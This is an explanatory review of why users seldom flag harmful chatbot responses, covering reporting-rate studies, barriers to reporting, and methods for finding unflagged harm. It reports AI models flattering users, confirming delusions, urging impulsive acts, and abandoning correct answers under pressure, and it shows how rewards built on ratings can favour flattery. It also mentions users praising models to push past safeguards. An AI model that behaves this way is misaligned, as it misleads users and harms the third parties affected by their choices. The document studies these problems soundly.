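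In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked AI companies to publish, for each type of harmful output, how they define it, how they detect it and how often users encounter it. Companies could estimate the frequency from a small sample of conversations, and software could pick out the medical or legal ones for experts to check. If a company published such an estimate alongside the number of confirmed safety flags for the same period, anyone could work out the share of harmful responses that users flag.

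### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In 2021 Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users about bad experiences in the previous seven days, such as bullying or unwanted sexual advances. This gave it a rough estimate of how many users had bad experiences, which it could compare with how many reported them. Bejar, who had returned to the company as a consultant, cited the figures in his email to Mark Zuckerberg that year and later described the survey to the US Senate. According to the email, 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people had reported it, and 2% of the reports had led Instagram to remove the content. Out of 10,000 users, that is 51 who reported a bad experience and one who saw the content removed.

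The 1% is a share of people, not of harmful posts, so a person who had five bad experiences in a week and reported only one would count as a reporter. The survey also relied on users' own judgement and memory. As Facebook's staff had found with teenagers' reports, reviewers often see nothing wrong with content that upset someone, so some of the unreported experiences might not have counted as harmful on review.

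Only the user sees a response in a private chat, while many people can see a public post. If 100 people see an abusive post and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A platform can therefore learn about a widely seen post even when nearly everyone ignores it. If only one person sees a response, the chance is 1%. The developer may still hear about a fault that recurs in thousands of chats, but will usually miss a rare one.

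The comparison could also be too pessimistic. Reporting somebody on Instagram can feel like an accusation, and a teenager may fear retaliation from a classmate. An assistant cannot retaliate, and the feedback button is directly below the response. But Instagram's survey counted only experiences that people recognised as bad. An assistant's users may never discover that an answer about medicine was wrong, and including such answers would make the reporting rate lower than one based on a survey.

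Complaints are sparse on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app where people can simply move on to the next video. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 27,000 people from 8 April to 8 May 2022. About 29% of them pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once. People in this group watched an average of 7,417 short videos each, yet 60% of them complained about fewer than one video in 1,000.

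That denominator includes every video, most of which were presumably harmless, and the two buttons mean different things, so the figures cannot show how often people reported harmful videos. About 8% of the people analysed complained about a video on a later viewing after letting it pass the first time. On average, they watched it for about 11 seconds the second time, compared with half a second the first. Many had probably skipped it at first without seeing what was wrong. People also skim long answers from assistants, and they seldom get the same answer twice.

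### Under-reported drug side effects

Medicine has the best evidence on under-reporting because researchers can sometimes find the cases that nobody reported. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects, for example by examining patients' records, and compared the total with the number reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

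Most side effects went unreported even when they were serious. In studies of general practice, the median under-reporting was 95% for all side effects and 80% for serious ones, so doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious case. In hospital studies, 95% of serious side effects went unreported. So a developer can't assume that users will flag the worst responses. BlenderBot 3's figures don't show whether chatbot users flag severe responses more often, because its list put mild and vile insults under the same code.

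The reporters in these studies were mainly doctors and other health professionals, who were trained to recognise side effects and could examine a patient who had not connected a rash with a new tablet. A private chat normally has no such second observer. The warfarin user was lucky that a pharmacist caught the mistake. This suggests that users will report a smaller share of harmful responses than doctors report of side effects, particularly when the harm is hard for a layperson to recognise.

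But doctors had to fill in a form about the patient's history, which takes far longer than two taps, and they may have been reluctant to report a reaction without being sure that the drug caused it. The review is also 20 years old, and reporting systems have since become easier to use. For an offensive response that a user recognises immediately, 6% could well be too low.

Instagram's 1%, the 6% from medicine and BlenderBot 3's 4 to 9% measure different things. Instagram's figure is based on people who remembered a bad experience, the medical figure on medical events, and BlenderBot 3's on offensive messages. BlenderBot 3's figure is the most relevant because users were talking privately to a chatbot and reviewers judged the same kind of message, but it is also the oldest evidence on chatbots and involves the easiest harm to notice.

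A developer can still use the range to avoid being falsely reassured by a low number of flags. Ten confirmed safety flags would mean about 110 harmful responses at a reporting rate of 9%, and 1,000 at 1%. The reporting rate may be below 1% for advice that sounds right but is dangerously wrong.

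## Why do people who meet a harmful response not report it?

To send a safety flag, a user must notice that the response is harmful, think it worth reporting, know that a channel exists, find the right option, accept the effort and the loss of privacy, and expect the flag to do some good. If 60% of the people who reached each of these six steps got past it, to use an invented figure, fewer than 5% would send a flag. The reporting rate can therefore be very low even when most people who reach a step get past it. Improving a single step may also help less than expected. In this example, raising one step from 60% to 90% would lift the reporting rate only to 7%.

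### Noticing the harm

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) directly tested whether people notice manipulation. Researchers showed 34 adults aged 18 to 29 eleven short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one people noticed when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old, and 29 noticed when a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed a chatbot padding out its answer to a simple coding question, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery.

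People missed manipulation when it looked like ordinary chatbot behaviour, when they got the answer they wanted, or when they trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user's courage after they had stopped taking their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming until they read a neutral reply that recommended talking to a healthcare professional.

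People probably notice less manipulation in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for it and they usually see only one reply. The participant's change of mind suggests that showing a second answer beside the first could help people notice it, but the researchers did not test whether this would lead anyone to flag a response.

Factual errors are also hard to notice, in their case because checking takes time. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one chatbot user described looking at the overall structure of an answer as "more of a gut check", and another admitted to copying and pasting without thinking when short of time. Someone who treats medical advice this way may never find out that a dose it gave was wrong.

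### Deciding that it is worth reporting

People can feel that something is wrong without seeing it as something to report to the developer. A participant in the manipulation study said that a chatbot's sudden personal question had "crossed a line" and made them uncomfortable, but did not call it manipulative. Others recognised manipulation and accepted it, including one who described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

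Many users work around a bad answer instead of complaining. Sharma and colleagues, from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University, interviewed 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities who used chatbots for tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly asked for help with everyday matters, including their health.

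When a chat went wrong, people often just repeated the request, and one did so "out of sheer laziness". If that failed, they started a new chat or tried another company's chatbot. Under time pressure, several accepted a worse answer and fixed it themselves. One said they would stop giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice.

Getting a better answer elsewhere is a sensible way to finish an essay, but it also removes the user's own reason to report a dangerous answer. If an assistant wrongly tells someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe and a pharmacist catches the mistake, that person now has the right advice, and a flag would help only other people.

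Some people do give feedback for the sake of others. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey, the most common motive for writing comments was "to contribute to AI development". It scored 159 on a measure that gave extra weight to each person's main motive, while social or ethical concerns scored 32. ChatGPT was only six months old at the time, and its early adopters may have met few responses that worried them, so the low score for these concerns does not prove that they ignored harm.

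A "harmful" option in the list of reasons for flagging a response might encourage more people to report harm, but nobody appears to have measured how many extra flags it brings in.

### Knowing about the control and finding it

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 people who had given no feedback through ChatGPT's interface for their reason.

| Reason for giving no feedback | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
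| Did not know about the option | 27 | 34.6% |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 | 26.9% |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 | 21.8% |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 | 9.0% |
| Other | 5 | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfied, but did not think feedback would help | 1 | 1.3% |

Of the 78, 34 either did not know about the option or did not know how to use it. The survey targeted people who had given feedback, so it cannot measure what share of ChatGPT users stay silent. The 78 may also differ from other silent users because they had volunteered for a survey about ChatGPT. The figures are from May 2023, and more people have presumably noticed the thumbs buttons since then.

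Some people still do not know that they can give a chatbot feedback. In the interviews by Sharma and colleagues, four of the five inexperienced users had not realised they could do so, whether by correcting it in the chat or in some other way. One explained that ChatGPT "never asked me to". An assistant could mention the reporting control when a user objects to an answer on a subject such as medicine. This would reach people when they have something to report, but the idea has not been tested.

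People who know they can report may still fail to find the right option. For example, some participants in the eBay study thought a thumbs-down was too trivial for serious harm. Facebook's redesigned form for young teenagers had a high completion rate, but that rate covers only those who had already opened the form, so it does not show how to reach people who cannot find the right option.

### Effort, privacy and embarrassment

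Of the people in the 2023 survey who had given feedback, 95% found it easy, but anyone who found it too difficult to give would be missing from that group. Pressing a button is also easier than explaining what was wrong. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed said they sometimes knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. The researchers also cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained feedback typed into the chat, some of it as brief as "wrong".

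To make feedback easier to explain, the team built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, open a panel where the model generated questions to clarify a vague complaint, or compare two answers side by side. Twenty people, all familiar with chatbots, completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

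| Feedback that people gave while writing | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Messages that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Messages that were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (difference not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, which the system added to the user's message. The improvement in specific feedback is more convincing. But participants described more mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher.

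This is the closest thing to a tested remedy for chatbot users' silence, but it was not tested on safety flags. The participants were correcting a draft they had agreed to produce, and each correction could improve it. A person who flags dangerous advice gets no comparable benefit and may not put up with extra work. Highlighting seems the most promising tool to borrow, because a user could mark the sentence about ibuprofen without explaining it. Clarifying questions would be safer after the flag has been sent, because a user who gives up on them will already have submitted it.

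There is much less evidence about privacy. A flag can send the developer the whole conversation, and about a fifth of the people in the 2023 survey used ChatGPT for personal advice or emotional support. The survey did not list privacy as a reason for not reporting, but only five of the 78 chose "Other", so privacy can hardly have been the main reason for many of them.

In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who regularly used AI companions and found that many had resigned themselves to losing their privacy. One said "that genie is out of the bottle". People who assume the company already has everything may see little extra harm in flagging a response. Others may accept that a company stores their chats but still not want an employee to read them.

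Embarrassment could matter more than general privacy concerns, especially when the chat is about sex or a relationship with a chatbot. One woman in the study posted a screenshot online of a chat with her chatbot companion. She deleted it within two hours because of the abuse she received, which she said included death threats. Her experience shows the stigma of sharing such a chat publicly, but whether embarrassment also stops people from sending a confidential flag is conjecture. A developer could test this by letting some users choose which messages to include in a flag and comparing how many flags they submit with how many other users do.

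### Expecting a result

Of the 152 people who had written comments to OpenAI, only 17 (11.2%) recalled any follow-up, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Twenty-nine percent agreed that OpenAI had dealt with the issue behind their feedback, and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed, which suggests that many could not tell.

The survey gives little support to the idea that people stop reporting because nothing happens. Only one of the 78 people who had given no feedback chose "dissatisfied, but did not think feedback would help". Among all respondents, 79% said they were likely to give feedback in future. They were mostly people who liked giving feedback, though, and they usually reported faults in the product. Someone who reports advice about suicide and hears nothing, as CCDH did with most of its reports, may be less willing to report again.

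A hostile reply to a report is probably worse than no reply, because it can drive users away, and a user who leaves will not send any more flags about that product. A few of the companion users interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that companies had blamed or ignored them when they reported a problem. One who had complained about Replika, a companion app, said a moderator answered with a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get past its safeguards. Another said they left a different app, Nomi.AI, because its developers became confrontational with people who raised problems. The companies might describe these exchanges differently, and the researchers recruited through Reddit communities, which attract people with strong feelings about companions.

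Designers who reviewed a Facebook-style reporting process for Sekwenz and colleagues noticed that it gave no confirmation, and some thought this could discourage people. Confirming that a flag has arrived takes the developer almost no effort. Telling the user that staff have corrected the answer would take more work but might do more good. No published experiment appears to have tested whether either message makes users of an AI assistant more likely to flag the next harmful response.

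### Self-blame, attachment and crisis

A user who gets a bad answer from an assistant may think they asked the question badly. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) found that people judging examples of AI misbehaviour at least partly blamed the human in every scenario. More knowledgeable participants often pointed to poor prompting. However, the participants were judging other people, and users may blame themselves less.

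Some users say that ChatGPT encourages this kind of blame. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, one user complained that when they pointed out false information, ChatGPT would reply that they had misunderstood. Users also advised each other on how to fix bad answers themselves, including by writing better prompts, starting a new chat and comparing several models. The study's categories of advice do not include reporting the answer to OpenAI.

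An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that self-blame prevents flags. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine following advice that turned out badly. They felt less responsible when the advice came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. But the participants had only followed a suggestion, whereas a chatbot user has also written the question. The warfarin user might blame the assistant for recommending ibuprofen and still blame themselves for not mentioning warfarin again. Researchers have measured whom people blame, but the effect of self-blame on flagging is still conjecture.

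Attachment to an assistant can lead people to correct it themselves. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) describes interviews with 20 companion users about biased or discriminatory replies. All of them described the companion as a kind of baby that people could teach or corrupt. Eleven had reasoned with it, and one compared this to "teaching a naughty child". Six had erased part of the conversation, and six had generated a new reply or rewritten the old one. Nine had given a low rating or pressed "dislike", so attachment does not always prevent feedback. One of the nine thought low ratings would improve the companion for everybody.

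These counts are evidence that attached users often deal with harm inside the chat, where the developer may not see it as a complaint. Some may also keep quiet because they fear that a flag will change the companion or lead the company to remove it. Users do fear this kind of loss. A participant in the study by Eom and colleagues described a model update as the companion "being ripped out of my arms". But the idea that this fear stops people from reporting is conjecture.

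People in a severe mental health crisis may be unable to see that anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Ninety-five came from the person affected and 90 from someone else, usually a relative or partner. Clinicians recorded loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise their condition, in 22% of the first-hand accounts and 60% of the second-hand ones. All four deaths by suicide appeared in second-hand accounts, since the people who died could not report them.

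Morrin and colleagues suggest that reduced insight may keep people from recognising or reporting delusions. They also note that relatives may simply report the more severe or obvious cases. In either case, a developer that hears only from users will miss part of the worst harm. Relatives could use a web form, but only if it accepts reports without the conversation.

In the same data, 12 of the 13 accounts about people under 18 came from the young people themselves, which does not support the assumption that they leave reporting to adults. However, the sample is small, and these were teenagers or children who had managed to find a support group's website. Parents may have sent so few accounts because they did not know what was in the chats. There is no good evidence on whether the youngest users can recognise a harmful response and report it.

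### Who reports, and how that distorts the picture

In the 2023 survey, frequent ChatGPT users, particularly daily ones, were more likely to have rated a response, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both links were weak, but they fit the more recent interviews, in which the users who did not know they could give feedback were the inexperienced ones. Flags therefore probably over-represent frequent and technically confident users and under-represent people who are new to assistants, in crisis or attached to an AI companion. Nobody outside the companies can check this against the flags.

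People who want harmful answers can distort ratings too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that, in one public collection of chatbot conversations, many of the poor-quality prompts that led to praise came from users trying to get past the model's safeguards. They praised the model to encourage it to go further. If they also pressed the thumbs-up, a developer might mistake a successful attack for a good response. The study also found that complaints generally followed poor answers, not refusals. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who worry that most negative feedback comes from people angry about a refusal, but the finding concerns complaints typed into the chat, and safety flags may be different.

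Unequal reporting can make a developer work on the wrong problem. Suppose an assistant gives professional programmers 1,000 answers containing dangerously insecure code, and gives newcomers 1,000 dangerous answers about medicines. The programmers flag 5% of theirs and the newcomers flag 0.5%. The developer receives 50 flags about code and five about medicines, and concludes that insecure code is ten times as common as dangerous medical answers. Fixing the code problem cuts flags by 91%, from 55 to five, but cuts harmful answers by only half.

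If a bigger button doubled everyone's reporting rate, some groups would still be underrepresented. A developer that had 50 flags about code and five about medicines would then have 100 and ten, and the comparison would be just as misleading. Developers testing a new control should therefore check who has started to flag responses as well as how many flags arrive. Account age would be a simple place to start, since developers already know it and new users are among the least likely to report.

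## Which harmful responses do users approve of?

Some harmful responses would go unflagged even with a perfect button, because the user likes them. The warfarin user was content with the ibuprofen advice and had no reason to complain until a pharmacist objected. When an assistant flatters someone, confirms a delusion or takes over a personal decision, the user may never hear an objection and may stay content.

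Satisfied users are more likely to press the thumbs-up. In ChatGPT, the "Safety or Legal concern" option appears only after a thumbs-down, so someone who enjoyed a response but wonders whether it was good for them has to rate it as bad to report that concern. Frik and colleagues point out that a vote also doesn't show what the user was reacting to, which could be flattery or good advice.

### Experiments on flattering assistants

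Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one poster who had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

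Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one that agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the critical one.

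| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People also liked the flattering version more. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the flattering responses 9% higher for quality. Participants also trusted the flattering version 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore have preferred the version that made people less willing to apologise.

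Participants did not seem to realise that the chatbot was flattering them. They called the flattering version "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical version. Many people who fail to flag flattery may therefore believe they have received an honest second opinion.

The third experiment made a somewhat artificial comparison between a flattering chatbot and a harshly critical one. Each person talked to only one of them. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. They had also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably been in the right. The imagined disputes provide better evidence that the flattery was undeserved, but nobody had a real relationship at stake in them. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not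 whether they later apologised.

People still favour flattery when they have a neutral option. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

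In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared flattering assistants with an ordinary one. They used four versions of the same OpenAI model, three of which had special instructions. The table leaves out a mildly flattering version.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy when a user kept disputing its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
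| Ordinary model | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

These figures come from automated tests. The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly above the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with them as much as they wanted. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

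Worryingly for developers, there was no sign in the ratings that the strongly flattering version abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure. In these tasks, though, which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. A preference for agreeable assistants may do little harm when someone is complaining about a pair of headphones, but much more when they are deciding whether to leave a partner.

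### Approval in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, examines what happens when people choose their own topics. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for three ways in which an assistant might undermine a person's judgement:

- **Reality distortion** leaves the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
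- **Value judgement distortion** replaces the user's own sense of right and wrong. In a severe case, the user says they trust only Claude's moral guidance.
- **Action distortion** leads people to act against their own values. Severe cases involve users who hand over decisions in many parts of their lives.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a mild case rated as moderate still meets it.

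| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when the user appeared to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research. Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, the highest rate of any topic, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

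Users had usually asked for the harmful responses they got. Some described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. They then came back with larger claims. Others asked whether they were wrong in a quarrel, and Claude called their partner "toxic". Others asked for romantic messages, and Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Users rarely pushed back, and people who have just received what they asked for have little reason to flag it.

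The thumbs-up rates come from a separate set of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them, the baseline in the table. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. This held across subjects, so the difference is not explained only by people rating personal advice more generously than computer code.

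Overall approval rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over roughly the same period. The two trends may have different causes, since better answers to ordinary questions would also raise approval. But a manager who watched only the thumbs-up rate would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

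The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Of the 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people who believed a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed continued belief in the theory rather than regret. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives did express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

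This difference probably explains the last column of the table. People who still believe the conspiracy theory have no reason to think Claude misled them, so they keep rating it highly. The low ratings for the other two kinds of distortion are less informative than they look, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would probably not have been counted, and neither would someone who regretted it but never told Claude. The data therefore can't show what share of people come to regret handing over a decision.

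The researchers list several other limits. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been for a useful part of a chat that also contained a distortion. Rating is voluntary. The harm is only potential, and some of these users may not have been harmed. Without a comparison response, nobody knows whether the same person would have preferred a more cautious answer. Cheng and colleagues provide such a comparison for quarrels, but randomly assigning people to have their delusions confirmed would be unethical.

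### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers had warned for some time that training on human preferences could encourage flattery. According to Fortune (2026), a 2024 paper from Anthropic attributed sycophancy partly to "human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". Training on such preferences seems to have made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more flattering in an update that OpenAI released in April 2025.

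OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this change and others in the update, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

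An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the scores are:

honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when *w* is below 0.4. At 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69, but at 0.5 the scores are 0.70 and 0.75. The developer could therefore start rewarding flattery unintentionally by giving users' ratings more weight. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed remains uncertain.

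OpenAI had some warning before the launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

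The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback may therefore have helped to reveal the problem as well as to cause it, although OpenAI does not say how much the feedback contributed or whether it included any safety flags.

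OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

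### How training on ratings can hide harm from flags

Training a model on ratings also changes which harms users are likely to flag. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 harmful responses a week. Users flag 4% of the 500 that annoy them and none of the 500 that please them. The developer receives 20 flags, a reporting rate of 2%.

The developer then trains the model to earn better ratings. Harmful responses that annoy people fall from 500 to 100, while those that please them rise from 500 to 900. The developer now receives four flags and may conclude that it has removed 80% of the harm, although the total has not changed. If it assumed that the reporting rate was still 2%, it would estimate 200 harmful responses instead of 1,000.

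The effect may be much weaker in real training, which uses more than ratings. *Who's in Charge?* includes a test of a preference model, which is software that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers selected 360 conversations that a Claude model had written to invite distortion, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of distorting replies much. This is better than users' ratings alone would suggest, but a developer could not rely on such a model to remove the problem.

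It is safest to treat learning users' preferences and measuring safety as separate uses of feedback. Ratings can help a developer learn which tone or format people like. But a drop in safety flags after training on ratings is poor evidence of improvement unless a check that does not depend on users also finds less harm.

### Is it harm if the user prefers it?

Adults are entitled to ask for encouragement and to let someone else decide what they should do. A developer that withholds the answer people want because it thinks they should want a different one is imposing its own values. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that deferring to others is not inherently a problem, that an AI may also disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, and that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

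One of the researchers' examples supports the objection. A tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that users know their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The researchers classified the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but the preference model scored it at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. Many people in that situation would also prefer the first reply. If the harmful category includes replies like this, some of the approval in the ratings reflects users' good judgement.

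The objection is weaker when people don't know what they are choosing. Someone who wants a pep talk has chosen one, but the participants who described a flattering chatbot as objective thought they were getting something else. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people recognize the flattery, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. A developer could test this by showing users two answers to their question and telling them which one came from a model instructed to take their side. If most people still chose that answer, it would be much harder to say that they had been misled.

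A user's preference also cannot show whether a response harmed someone else. In a quarrel, the person who is owed an apology never sees the chat and cannot rate the response. If an assistant persuades a user that their partner is "toxic", a thumbs-up records only the user's opinion, even though the response affects both of them.

Later regret is probably the most useful evidence for personal decisions. A developer could ask users, a month after they sent a message the assistant wrote, whether they were glad they sent it. The developer would need a comparison group, because people also regret messages they write themselves. Suppose 80 out of 1,000 users regret sending the assistant's message, compared with 30 out of 1,000 who received only suggestions and wrote their own. The extra 50 would be evidence of harm, particularly if the developer had assigned users to the two kinds of help at random.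 Otherwise, the users who asked for a complete message might have been in worse quarrels. Anthropic would have to ask users inside the product, because it separates feedback from their accounts.

Regret can also be a misleading signal. Someone may regret an honest message because the other person took it badly, or be glad of a cruel one because it won the argument. Some harms may be too gradual for people to connect with the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that flattering AI had this effect over time, and a user who finds friends more tiring might blame them rather than the assistant.

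Regret is least useful as a sign of harm when the user is deluded. Most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs still held them, so they would probably respond favourably again to a follow-up question and also rate well on a measure of long-term satisfaction like the one OpenAI proposed. In these cases, the developer has to check whether the belief is true, or hear from someone who knows the user, such as a relative who has watched them cut off their friends.

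## How can a developer find the harm that users do not flag?

To find unflagged harm, a developer can have people read randomly chosen conversations, run automated classifiers, survey randomly chosen users, and study complaints people make outside the product. For example, a doctor reading the conversation of the user who went to bed relieved despite crushing chest pain would immediately see the danger, which that user would never flag. Each method still misses some kinds of harm.

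### Reading a random sample

A developer can review a sample in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. The share of harmful conversations in the sample is then a fair estimate of the share in the whole product, whether users noticed the harm, enjoyed it or were too embarrassed to report it. Using this method, Meta's crowdworkers found inappropriate messages from BlenderBot 3 at about eleven times the rate at which users flagged them.

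Serious harm is usually rarer than rudeness, though, so a small sample may contain none of it. Suppose a share *p* of all conversations is harmful. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

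n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations in full and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. The table applies the rule to an assistant with a million conversations a week, assuming each conversation takes ten minutes to read.

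| Conversations read, with no harm found | Reading time | Highest likely rate | Harmful conversations a week that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 hours | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 0.01% | 100 |

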